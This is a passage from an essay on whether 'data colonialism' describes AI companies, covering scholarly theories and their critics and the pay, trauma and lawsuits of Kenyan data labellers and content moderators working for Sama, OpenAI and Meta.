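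The most specific demands come from the Global Circle for Reparations and Healing, a coalition of African and African-descended leaders that took its demands to the Vatican in 2022. The Community Voice (2026), a Kansas newspaper, reports that the group now considers three of them met: recognition of the church's role, an apology and an official papal document. The group still wants the church to make reparations, fully rescind the bulls and accept responsibility for repairing the lasting damage.

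The Vatican would lose almost nothing by rescinding the bulls. Officials may fear that doing so now would imply the bulls had been valid until now. France overcame a similar difficulty. Attiogbe Atayi notes in the JURIST commentary that three days after the apology, the French National Assembly voted 254 to 0 to repeal the Code Noir, the 1685 decree on slavery in French colonies, which had long since lost its legal force. She also wants seminaries, schools and universities to teach this history honestly, and the church to work out local remedies with the communities affected.

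Reparations would cost much more, and critics can argue for them using the encyclical's own reasoning about the many contributors to data. Enslaved people contributed to the wealth of some Catholic institutions, with far less choice than any internet user has. In 1838 the Maryland Jesuits sold 272 men, women and children to Louisiana sugar planters, and the money helped save what is now Georgetown University. According to Catholic Standard's *At Georgetown University, panelists see pope’s apology on slavery*, the university has pledged to raise $100 million for a foundation for truth and reconciliation with the descendants. The Vatican has made no comparable commitment.

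## The theory of data colonialism and its critics

Scholars had been comparing technology companies with colonial powers for years before Leo XIV wrote about health data. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian lists five books on AI or the internet since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in the title. He adds that other scholars have cited Couldry and Mejias's article *Data colonialism* (2018) more than 2,000 times. Digital rights activists in poorer countries also helped develop the idea, according to Nothias's *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (2025).

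Writers on data colonialism disagree about who the colonised people are. Some mean everyone who uses digital services and others mean poorer countries, so evidence against one version may not affect the other. An example makes the two versions easier to compare. A woman who owns a small tailoring business in Nairobi uses a free American chatbot on her phone to write messages to her suppliers, and one evening she asks it about her son's cough.

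### Human life as raw material

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies appropriate human life by turning it into data, as colonisers once appropriated land. They use "data" narrowly, to mean information that passes from people's lives into systems that store and process it for profit. A shopping list counts as data in this sense if it is in a Google app, but not if it is on paper.

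Couldry and Mejias also think that, just as colonies supplied much of the wealth behind industrial capitalism, data is now preparing the way for a new stage of capitalism, which they say it is too early to name. Factory owners profited from what people did at work, but a company that collects data can also profit from people who are chatting or looking at photographs and don't know they are producing anything. One of their examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who used an app to remind her to drink water.

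Couldry and Mejias say there is "nothing metaphorical" about this colonialism, but they don't claim that it looks like the old one. They separate colonialism's form, which included soldiers, settlers and plantations and varied a great deal, from its function, which was to acquire resources on a large scale and get economic value out of them. They think the function has not changed.

In the Nairobi example, the resource is the tailor's messages. Companies that offer free chatbots often keep users' conversations and train later models on them unless the user opts out. One message about buttons is worth almost nothing, but millions of conversations help a company improve a product it sells. A user in Toronto supplies the same resource, so Couldry and Mejias would count her as colonised too. They add that the effects are worse for people whom the old colonialism also harmed. They treat Chinese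 and Western technology companies as the two centres of this power.

The theory of data colonialism predates ChatGPT and mainly concerns apps, social media and business tracking systems. It fits chatbots less well because developers get most of a model's training text from websites and books rather than from tracking their users.

Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, admires their work but doubts the comparison with land. In *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, Arun (2025) points out that data does not exist in raw form, because somebody has to decide what to record and how to classify it. She thinks the harm is often more like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers than stealing a community's land. For example, if a lender's software labels the tailor a bad risk because its categories don't fit informal businesses, the label hurts her more than the copying of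 her data does.

### Foreign ownership

Michael Kwet, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technology in South African schools, focuses on ownership. In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) argues that American multinationals exercise imperial control over poorer countries through software, hardware and network connections, which lets them collect rent, such as licence fees, and carry out surveillance. In a later essay with the same title, he defines digital colonialism as using digital technology to dominate "another nation or territory", so the colonised party is a country rather than a user.

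Kwet compares today's data centres and cables with the ports and railways that colonial powers built to get raw materials out. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Free software gives poorer countries programs that they can run, study and change for themselves.
2. Cloud services take away much of this freedom, because the program runs on a foreign company's machines.
3. The companies with the most data make the best AI, which attracts more users and brings in more data.
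4. Poorer countries supply data and cheap labour, then rely on foreign companies for the finished services.

Schools are his main example. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments when he wrote the essay. He thinks children who learn on one company's software, including those who become programmers, tend to stay with it as adults.

If the chatbot company deleted the tailor's messages every night, Couldry and Mejias would have much less to object to, but Kwet's complaint would hardly change. Foreign companies would still own the chatbot, the phone's operating system and the data centre, and Kenya still couldn't easily replace them. An open-weight model would help, because a Kenyan firm could run it on its own machines, but the firm would still need imported chips.

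### Imported systems and "decolonial AI"

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, wrote in 2020 about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. She argued that this new colonialism is driven by corporate interests rather than by governments and armies, as the old one was. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), her view is that companies bring in technology that carries foreign values and interests, with little local scrutiny or control. She also thought that imported AI is poorly suited to African problems and holds back local products.

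By Birhane's standard, it matters whether the chatbot understands the tailor when she mixes Swahili and English, and whether it applies American law when she asks about her lease. But even a chatbot that served her very well could put a Kenyan competitor out of business. These are separate harms, and researchers can measure each of them, so Birhane's argument can be tested even though she can object to both a bad chatbot and a good one.

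In 2020, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png published a proposal for "decolonial AI". They drew on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used the word "coloniality" for the hierarchies of race and knowledge that outlived colonial rule. They looked for such hierarchies in who does the tedious work of making AI, whom companies test new systems on, and whose ideas of fairness developers use. One of their examples was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods in Nigeria's 2015 election.

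Their version requires the least from the industry, because a company could adopt many of their suggestions without giving up ownership of anything. In the tailor's case, they would ask whether people like her had any say in the chatbot's design. Png later described a "paradox of participation". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains this as including people from poorer countries in discussions of AI but not in decisions about money and priorities.

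Some recent evidence supports the part about knowledge. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot identical prompts, asking for stories about characters whose names suggested a particular race and gender, and for answers to questions about "development". They found racial hierarchies, differences in how the stories portrayed men and women, and a Western-centred view of the world.

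This small exploratory study did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs. A sceptic could also say that a model trained mostly on Western text will repeat Western ideas even if nobody is dominating anyone. Mohamed, Png and Isaac could accept that explanation, because colonial hierarchies can survive without anyone intending them to.

### *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao reported on these arguments in a 2022 series that began with MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) is mainly about OpenAI. In an interview, Griffith Review's *Age of the tech empires* (2026), she gives four parallels between AI companies and empires:

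- Resources: they take enormous quantities of things that mostly do not belong to them, and rewrite the rules to suggest that these were always theirs.
- Labour: they exploit the people who help make AI, and then sell AI as a way of replacing workers.
- Knowledge: they hire so many AI researchers that they distort the science, and they censor research that would harm them.
- Mission: they say the world contains evil empires, so they must be a good empire that brings progress to humanity.

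The comparison to taking resources fits books and pictures that companies used without asking, but the companies do not always get to change the rules. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

The parallel with colonial labour holds only in part. Colonial governments often forced people to work because they could not get enough workers, while a technology that replaces workers removes the need for them. Being replaced may be just as bad for workers, but the history of empires gives little guidance about it.

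Her point about knowledge describes a real problem, but not one specific to empires, since tobacco companies also paid for research that suited them. The talk of a mission resembles how colonial powers justified themselves, but the resemblance is weak evidence on its own.

Hao also argues that the companies have become more powerful than almost any country. Slobodian disagrees and says that governments have become much better at blocking digital services or forcing companies to obey. Italy's data protection authority, for example, got ChatGPT taken offline there for about a month in 2023, whereas colonies could not easily remove their rulers.

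In Hao's version, the main victims are the workers, writers and communities that supply what AI needs, so the tailor is not really among the colonised. Hao is less convincing about the governments of those communities. She says that many developing countries want data centres for economic reasons but "don't realise" how much they are giving up. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 against writing about former colonies as victims who make no choices of their own. Some of these governments may have understood what they were giving up and wanted the data centres anyway, as Hao herself allows.

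In the interview that KANW carried, she also discussed the encyclical. She said she had first suspected Anthropic of trying to capture the church, as she thinks AI companies have tried to capture the media and policymakers. The text was too critical of such companies to fit that suspicion, but she was still unsure whether Anthropic would gain influence over the church or the church over Anthropic.

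Leo XIV's comparison combines several of these theories. Like Couldry and Mejias, he writes about the taking of data, but he has in mind people in poor and fragile regions, which is closer to the work of Kwet and Birhane.

### Who counts as colonised

In their 2026 review *Colonialismo digital*, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo found three uses of the term "digital colonialism" in 51 academic works. Some writers compare technology companies with colonisers and users with the colonised. Others describe a new stage of colonialism in which companies dominate states and institutions. One of these studies treats Spain, a former imperial power, as a "digital colony". The remaining writers argue that powerful countries still dominate their former colonies, now through technology.

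The review cites Couldry and Mejias's 2019 work as an example of the metaphorical use of "colonialism", a description they would surely reject. The confusion is understandable, because they want one theory to cover a novelist in Ireland and also explain why Africans fare worse.

| Version | Who is colonised | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Couldry and Mejias | Everyone whose life companies turn into data | Users get fair value and a real say in how companies use their data |
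| Kwet | Poorer countries | These countries can replace foreign systems about as easily as rich ones can |
| Birhane | African societies that import AI | Imported AI meets local needs and local firms grow alongside it |
| Mohamed, Png and Isaac | Groups that colonial rule ranked lowest, wherever they live | These groups help shape AI and it serves them equally well |
| Hao | People and places that supply AI's inputs | Suppliers get a fair price and can turn down a bad offer |

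Kwet's argument about South Africa needs a comparison with rich countries, because many of them also depend on American software. A German ministry that runs on Microsoft products is dependent, but Germany could pay for a replacement if it had to. Kwet has to show that South Africa's dependence is different in kind, or at least much harder to escape.

### No soldiers and no governor

The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies' methods lack brutal physical violence and so are not colonial. They preferred the term "data extractivism". No one has conquered Kenya to collect its people's conversations with chatbots, and no AI company governs the country or settles people there.

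Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, accept that violence has a smaller role today, but reply that colonial powers also used laws and supposedly scientific record-keeping, especially once their rule was established. They argue that the core of colonialism was a view of the world's resources that let a few people claim those resources as if by right.

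This reply only partly succeeds. Colonial laws worked because everyone knew that soldiers would enforce them, so the later methods depended on the earlier violence. The function they describe is also very broad. It covers an Australian mining company that acquires resources on a large scale and gets value from them, even if the company does so on fair terms and with the consent of everyone involved.

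They have better support in history. The East India Company traded in India for about 150 years before it won the right to tax Bengal, so a relationship can become colonial long after it starts. Slobodian, who is generally sceptical about the word, notes that empires usually ruled through local middlemen. The absence of foreign officials is therefore weaker evidence against colonialism than it seems.

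Arun adds that law can give companies power without a colonial governor. Contracts and trade secrets let them keep exclusive control of data, and companies also lobby lawmakers and the World Trade Organization for rules that suit them. She suggests "corporate imperialism" is a useful description of this. If a trade agreement stopped Kenya from requiring companies to store certain data at home, the tailor's parliament would have less power over her data. That would still be very different from colonial rule, because Kenya's government could refuse to sign or later withdraw.

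### Users who agree and benefit

Couldry and Mejias compare agreements like the chatbot terms the tailor accepted with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people in the Americas. It told them, in a language they did not understand, to accept Spanish rule or face dispossession and enslavement. The comparison fits the incomprehensible wording well but the consequences very badly. If the tailor refuses the terms, she loses an app that saves her an hour a week, while the people who heard the *Requerimiento* could lose their land and freedom.

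A better reply is that people are often pressured to agree. Couldry and Mejias told the LSE Review of Books that companies often obtain consent through "market pressures", even under the European Union's data protection law. A tailor whose suppliers all take orders through one app can hardly avoid using it. LSE's *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024) adds that people agree to one service at a time and never see the whole pattern. But a pattern of small, harmless deals is not necessarily harmful, so somebody still has to show what damage it does.

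Slobodian thinks critics underestimate the pleasure and convenience people get from their phones. He also points out that people could hardly fail to notice colonial rule, while users often need someone to tell them they are oppressed. More than half of Americans own shares in large technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds. He suggests calling such people "digital creoles", because the companies both exploit and enrich them.

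Couldry and Mejias accept part of this, saying that some users benefit because other people do badly paid work, such as removing violent videos. But if a comfortable user in London gains from someone else's bad job in Manila, it is misleading to call both people colonised, and this seems to be the weakest part of their theory.

The objection is weaker against Kwet or Birhane. The tailor probably owns no shares in the company, and a free service can limit her choices while it helps her. Toussaint Nothias warns in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics* that people should not "conflate free of charge and free". He has studied zero-rating, in which mobile networks let customers use selected services without paying for data. If the chatbot is free but every other website uses up the tailor's credit, she may ask the chatbot everything.

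Steve Inskeep, who interviewed Hao on KANW, raised a related objection. People have always made new uses of what others create, he said, so a technology leader might call this ordinary economic activity. Hao replied that earlier uses of public knowledge made the economy grow for everyone, while AI companies want to become the only providers of knowledge work and are shrinking most people's share. Her fear is reasonable but not yet established as fact. The American payroll study found that overall employment had kept growing, although young people in exposed jobs had lost out.

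### "Capitalism" or "monopoly" as an explanation

Slobodian says describing corporate power as "empire" does no harm but "adds little analytically". Couldry and Mejias make a similar complaint about Kwet's theory, which they think could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism in a neocolonial setting. Surveillance capitalism is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for businesses that profit from predicting and influencing people's behaviour.

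*Making data colonialism liveable* uses history to defend its authors' theory. It argues that only one earlier event, the beginning of colonialism around 1500, opened up so many new resources to exploitation. It also argues that nobody can explain capitalism properly without the plantations and slavery that helped it grow.

The second argument is right about the past but does not settle what data companies are doing now. A bank may owe its early growth to the slave trade, but it isn't trading in slaves when it sells a mortgage today. Taking shared resources also has precedents other than colonialism. English landowners enclosed common land over several centuries, mostly at the expense of other English people.

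"Colonialism" is useful as an explanation only if it predicts something that "capitalism" and "monopoly" do not. If monopoly is the problem, breaking an American chatbot company into five American companies should largely solve it. Kwet would say that Kenya would still depend on the United States afterward. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* uses the theory in this limited way, to justify treating unequal access to AI as a lasting condition that competition will not quickly remove, though it is too early to know whether that is correct.

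Researchers could also compare Kenya with its neighbour Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years. If companies treat people in both countries equally badly, poverty or weak regulation probably explains more than colonial history does. If Kenyans' experience reflects the language, laws and trade links the British left behind, the history matters. The Spanish review mentions research showing that undersea cables around Africa follow old slave-trading routes, but this is not good evidence of colonial influence, because ships and cables both tend to follow the coast and connect the same ports.

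### Does the word diminish the violence of the past?

Some critics think the comparison is wrong even if it is useful. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo report that Casilli and Stefano Calzati think the comparison trivialises colonial history and equates very different histories. Casilli wanted evidence of specific colonial patterns, such as Western systems of knowledge and work replacing local ones.

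Kenya's history shows why people might find the word "colonialism" offensive in this context. During the Mau Mau uprising in the 1950s, the British colonial government detained tens of thousands of people in camps, and many of them were tortured. In 2013 Britain agreed to compensate more than 5,000 survivors. The tailor's grandmother could have been in one of those camps, and she might reasonably object to hearing that a chatbot's terms of service continue colonialism.

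Couldry and Mejias anticipated the charge that they ignore the violence of colonialism. They write that data colonialism is "certainly not a new slavery", and recall that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, criticised people for using the word "slavery" for every bad thing. They say they are comparing what colonialism did economically, not how much people suffered. This is a fair answer, but the word "colonialism" is so powerful largely because of that violence, and most people who see it in a headline will not know that the comparison is economic.

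García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would reserve "digital colonialism" for the continuing domination of countries that were once colonies. They recommend "data extractivism" for the relation between companies and users in general, and "digital coloniality" for the new stage. The first two suggestions are sensible because the terms make clear who the victims are supposed to be. The third seems likely to cause more confusion, since few people outside universities know the difference between colonialism and coloniality.

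They also warn that physical violence has not disappeared and continues in conflicts over mines and other parts of the digital supply chain. A theory of AI that covers only users' data would leave out the people in the most danger.

### Five questions

Couldry and Mejias say that colonialism's function involves "illegitimate" appropriation. Without that word, their description would also fit ordinary businesses that buy raw materials. People who disagree about the term can still find out whether a particular arrangement is legitimate by asking five questions:

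1. What do outsiders take?
2. Who takes it, and on whose behalf?
3. On what terms do they take it?
4. Who gains?
5. Can the people affected refuse?

An example from colonial Kenya shows why these questions need to be asked together. In the early 1900s, British officials imposed a tax on huts, and many Africans could get the money only by working for European settlers. A visitor to a settler's farm would have seen workers arriving by themselves and receiving wages, much as on a farm in England. The difference becomes clear from the terms of the work and the workers' chance of refusing it. The colonial government had given the settlers land and created the need for cash, and it punished people who did not pay the tax.

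Ordinary trade can also be very unfair. A Kenyan flower grower may get a poor price from a Dutch supermarket, but he can look for another buyer, and Kenya's parliament can change the law on exports. If he has no other buyer, he is dependent. The relationship starts to look colonial when the outsiders also control the rules and use them to keep him from finding another buyer.

Knowing who gains is not enough to settle a case, because some local people also did well out of colonial trade. The second question matters for a similar reason. A Kenyan ministry that hands over data could be making its own decision for the public's benefit or acting as a middleman for a foreign company. As with health records, whole communities and countries must also be able to refuse, not just individuals.

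Even the worst answers would not satisfy a critic who thinks that colonialism requires rule over a territory. At most they could show neocolonialism.

The answers suggest that the tailor is making a rather one-sided trade. An American company copies her messages on terms she cannot negotiate, although she may be able to opt out of training. She saves time, and the company gets a little data and perhaps a loyal customer. She can stop using the chatbot tomorrow. Her position would be much worse if Kenya's tax office answered questions only through that chatbot and the company could make the government change its policies by threatening to switch it off.

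## Data workers in Kenya

Some people in Nairobi help make AI systems as well as use them. Clarke and Stiver (2026), in *New Forms of Slavery in the World of AI*, count data labelling as part of "the silent work of millions of people" that Leo XIV describes in paragraph 173. The data workers' case is easier to judge than the tailor's because there are payslips, contracts and court rulings to examine.

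### Labelling, rating and moderation

Labellers assign categories to examples so that software can learn to recognise those categories. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the project using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four employees. About three dozen workers read the passages and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT to filter out such text before users saw it.

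Raters usually work on a model that already produces answers. They pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they pick. Moderators decide whether posts on a social network break its rules. Their decisions can also be used as labels to train software that makes the same kind of decision.

Much of the labelling takes judgment. One Sama labeller asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which it was unclear whether a character had consented to sex, and the document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. Labellers also have to work quickly. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, while Sama said the target was 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words.

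AI companies seldom employ Kenya's data workers themselves. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, describes two kinds of intermediary. An outsourcing firm like Sama signs a contract with the AI company, then hires, supervises and pays staff in an office. A crowdwork platform offers small tasks to anyone with an account.

With either kind, the client chooses the work but somebody else is responsible for the worker, so each can blame the other when something goes wrong. OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health care. In February 2022 Sama delivered 1,400 images to OpenAI for $787.50, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse material. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and called the episode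 a miscommunication.

### What OpenAI paid and what the workers got

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Perrigo's figures allow a rough comparison:

| | Dollars per hour | Share of OpenAI's price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior labellers, take-home pay | 1.32 to 1.44 | 11% to 12% |
| Senior labellers, take-home pay | up to 2.00 | up to 16% |
| Take-home pay according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 | 12% to 30% |
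| Legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 | 12% |

Sama said the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and the senior staff who checked the labels, so the rest was not all profit. But even if every junior labeller had a senior one checking their work full time, the two together would have taken home at most $3.44, or 28% of the price. Only Sama's accounts could show how much of the remainder it kept.

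Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs, so whether the labellers were paid below the minimum depends on which job theirs is compared with. Junior labellers took home 5% to 13% less than the minimum for a receptionist, but this overstates the gap because it compares pay after tax with a minimum set before tax. Their basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month was about 55% above the minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, then roughly 13,600 shillings. The government raised that minimum to about 16,100 shillings in late 2024.

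The junior labellers also got a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was so explicit. Over 20 working days, that would have come to a little over two cents per passage for someone who read 150 a day, or five cents at Sama's figure of 70 a day.

OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay more. It said the contracts ended up being worth about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Doubling everyone's take-home pay for those hours would have cost it another $16,000 to $24,000. Ten months after the work ended, investors were discussing a valuation of $29 billion. The low pay therefore reflects the workers' weak bargaining position more than OpenAI's budget.

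Pay may be worse outside the large offices. Koebler (2026) writes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan labellers often earn "just a few dollars a day", whereas a full shift on the OpenAI project paid about $12. This is probably because work on platforms is irregular, and people earn nothing while they wait for tasks.

### The moderators' lawsuits against Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened a moderation centre in Nairobi with Sama in 2019. That year Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had led more than 100 colleagues in trying to organise, according to MediaWell. In May 2022 he sued both companies, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting.

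A larger case followed in March 2023, after Sama decided to give up moderation and dismissed more than 180 moderators, many of them from other African countries. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* sets out their allegations that Sama and Meta were punishing them for organising, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta replied that it was not their employer and that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based abroad. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is more than $8 million each, which looks more like an opening demand than a measure of their losses.

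The courts have mostly rejected Meta's attempts to stay out of the case. In an interim ruling in June 2023, a judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer". Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) describes this as probably the first ruling of its kind in the world, though Foxglove campaigns for the workers. Conflict of Laws reports that mediation then failed and that the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of "buying time". In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

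The moderators said that Sama and Meta had ignored court orders to keep paying them while the case went on. In December 2023, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi found that Meta had acted lawfully and was not in contempt, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023).

None of these rulings decides whether the allegations are true. Nderi was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling, nearly four years after Motaung sued. One of the petitioners, Kiana Monique Arendse, told allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the long legal fight had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. Meta has far more money to sustain a long case than she does. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, was still calling for compensation, investigations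 and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

In a newer case, thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has also held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling could matter more than compensation, because it would let workers bargain before they are harmed.

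### A bill to protect the outsourcing industry

After the appeal ruling, Sama took its problem to Kenya's president, William Ruto. In December 2024, Ruto told a public meeting that he was preparing to sign a bill that he claimed would stop people from suing outsourcing companies in Kenya. TIME quotes him saying of Sama that "they had real trouble".

Reporters disagree about what the bill does. TechCabal's headline, *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, describes nearly the opposite of what Ruto promised. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the bill mainly moves responsibility from the client to the contractor. Workers could then sue Sama but not Meta, which has far more money. Unions fear something like this, and in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), labour leaders object that three clauses would shield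 multinational technology firms.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, says Kenya needs such measures to compete for outsourcing work (Kihaki, 2024, *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*). Thirty-five tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in 2025. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they allege that technology companies lobbied for it and threatened to withdraw their investments. In July 2026 the bill was still before the National Assembly.

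A foreign company that uses the threat of leaving to change a country's labour law is doing what critics of neocolonialism describe, even though companies lobby everywhere and a government may sincerely believe that lawsuits will cost the country jobs. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, counted at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, and found that the agreements and negotiations behind many of them remain largely hidden from Kenyans. This secrecy makes it hard to tell how far such pressure has gone.

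### What surveys of data workers can show

Lawsuits and news reports tend to focus on the worst cases, so surveys are a useful check. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, gives companies up to ten points for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. It surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries for its 2023 ratings of 15 online work platforms. Remotasks, a labelling platform that belonged to the American company Scale AI and had many Kenyan workers, got one point.

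The International Labour Organization has better figures on pay, although they are older. In 2017 it surveyed 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small tasks on five platforms. They averaged $4.43 an hour for paid tasks. When the time they spent looking for work and taking unpaid tests is included, they averaged $3.31 an hour, and half earned less than $2.16.

The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, began publishing in 2024. Data workers in Kenya and several other countries investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as essays, films and other testimony. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whom Koebler met in Nairobi, wrote one of the essays. He spent eight hours a day labelling pornography, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot for lonely people. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and is now secretary general of Kenya's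 Data Labelers Association. A questionnaire would probably have missed much of what he describes, but his account can't establish how many other workers are in the same position.

In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem published interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and elsewhere, and recorded about 60 cases of psychological harm. With a self-selected sample like this, researchers can show that a practice exists, but they cannot estimate the average wage or the share of workers who are ill. People who agree to talk to a labour rights group may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The sample may also understate the harm, because the most traumatised people may not want to talk, and secrecy agreements frighten others into silence.

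Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the 185 moderators in the Meta case and diagnosed PTSD in all of them, mostly with severe symptoms. These findings call for caution because the moderators were suing for compensation and there was no comparison group. But the evidence is stronger than those limits suggest. Sama cut only about 200 jobs when it withdrew from moderation, so these 144 people were probably most of the workforce at the time. Even if everyone else was healthy, the rate of illness would be very high. A court would still have to decide how much of it the job caused, since some of the moderators had fled wars.

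Nobody knows how many data workers there are in the world. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives an estimate of 100,000 for contract moderators alone. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people did some kind of online gig work, including design and translation. An earlier count by Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany shows why the range is so wide. They found 163 million registered profiles on online work platforms, but estimated that only 14 million of the people registered had ever got a job there, and that about 3 million had done a substantial amount of work. The pope's "millions" is therefore plausible, partly because he also counts other kinds of work, including mining.

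### Are bad jobs better than none?

Defenders of the industry argue that Kenyans take these jobs because their other options are worse. Most Kenyan workers are in the informal sector, without contracts or sick pay. Sama says it provides living wages, medical cover and mental health support, and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

Some good evidence supports this view. The economists David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Simone Wahnschafft tested Sama's programme for young people in Nairobi in a randomised trial published in 2021. Those who got training and a job referral went on to earn more and had less unemployment than those who got neither. Unlike Sama's own figures, the trial compares similar people with and without the opportunity.

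When Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI, managers said they did not want to expose employees to such material again. One worker recalled that the labellers objected because they were supporting their families with the job. Most then moved to other work without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. Anyone who simply wants AI companies to leave Kenya has to explain what these workers should do instead.

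But the trial measured earnings and employment, and most digital work does not involve reading about child abuse. Economists expect dangerous jobs to pay extra, because otherwise people would choose safer ones, but this only happens if applicants know about the danger. Labellers who have signed strict secrecy agreements cannot easily warn the next applicants, so employers can fill the jobs without paying properly for the risk. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

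The income is also insecure. In March 2024 Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya with almost no warning. In February 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling private footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it showing people having sex or using the toilet. Within two months Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but doesn't prove it. Sama said it had followed Kenya's redundancy law and would offer counselling, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

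Workers in richer countries face the same risk. In 2025 Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A small union is asking a court to cancel the layoffs. The main Spanish unions had already negotiated a redundancy package, and Spain has public unemployment benefits. Most Kenyans who lose a job get no such benefits, so a similar decision by Meta hurts them more.

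The defence is a good answer to people who think no one should offer this work, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair. Leo XIII argued that bad terms do not become just because a worker accepts them out of need. That seems right here too, because OpenAI could easily have afforded better terms.

### Specialists and machines

Demand for routine labelling may be shrinking. Karen Hao said in her NPR interview that graduates, lawyers, doctors and scientists in the United States increasingly do data annotation. Modern models handle simple tasks well, so developers want people who can find mistakes in a contract or a diagnosis. In October 2025 Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said it paid them more than $85 an hour on average, over 40 times what the best-paid Sama workers took home, according to Perrigo's account. A month earlier xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off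 about 500 general annotators and announced that it would hire many more specialists.

A degree does not guarantee data workers specialist pay. One of the Sama moderators Hellerstein interviewed had taught university science in his home country. Companies that set their rates by country, or recruit only where their clients are, would leave people like him with the worst work.

AI models are also taking over some of the labelling. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic and others use AI models to rate other models' answers. Automation could spare workers from reading terrible things, but it would also take away their income. In early 2026, however, Meta was still using more than a thousand people in Nairobi for its glasses.

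### Answers to the five questions

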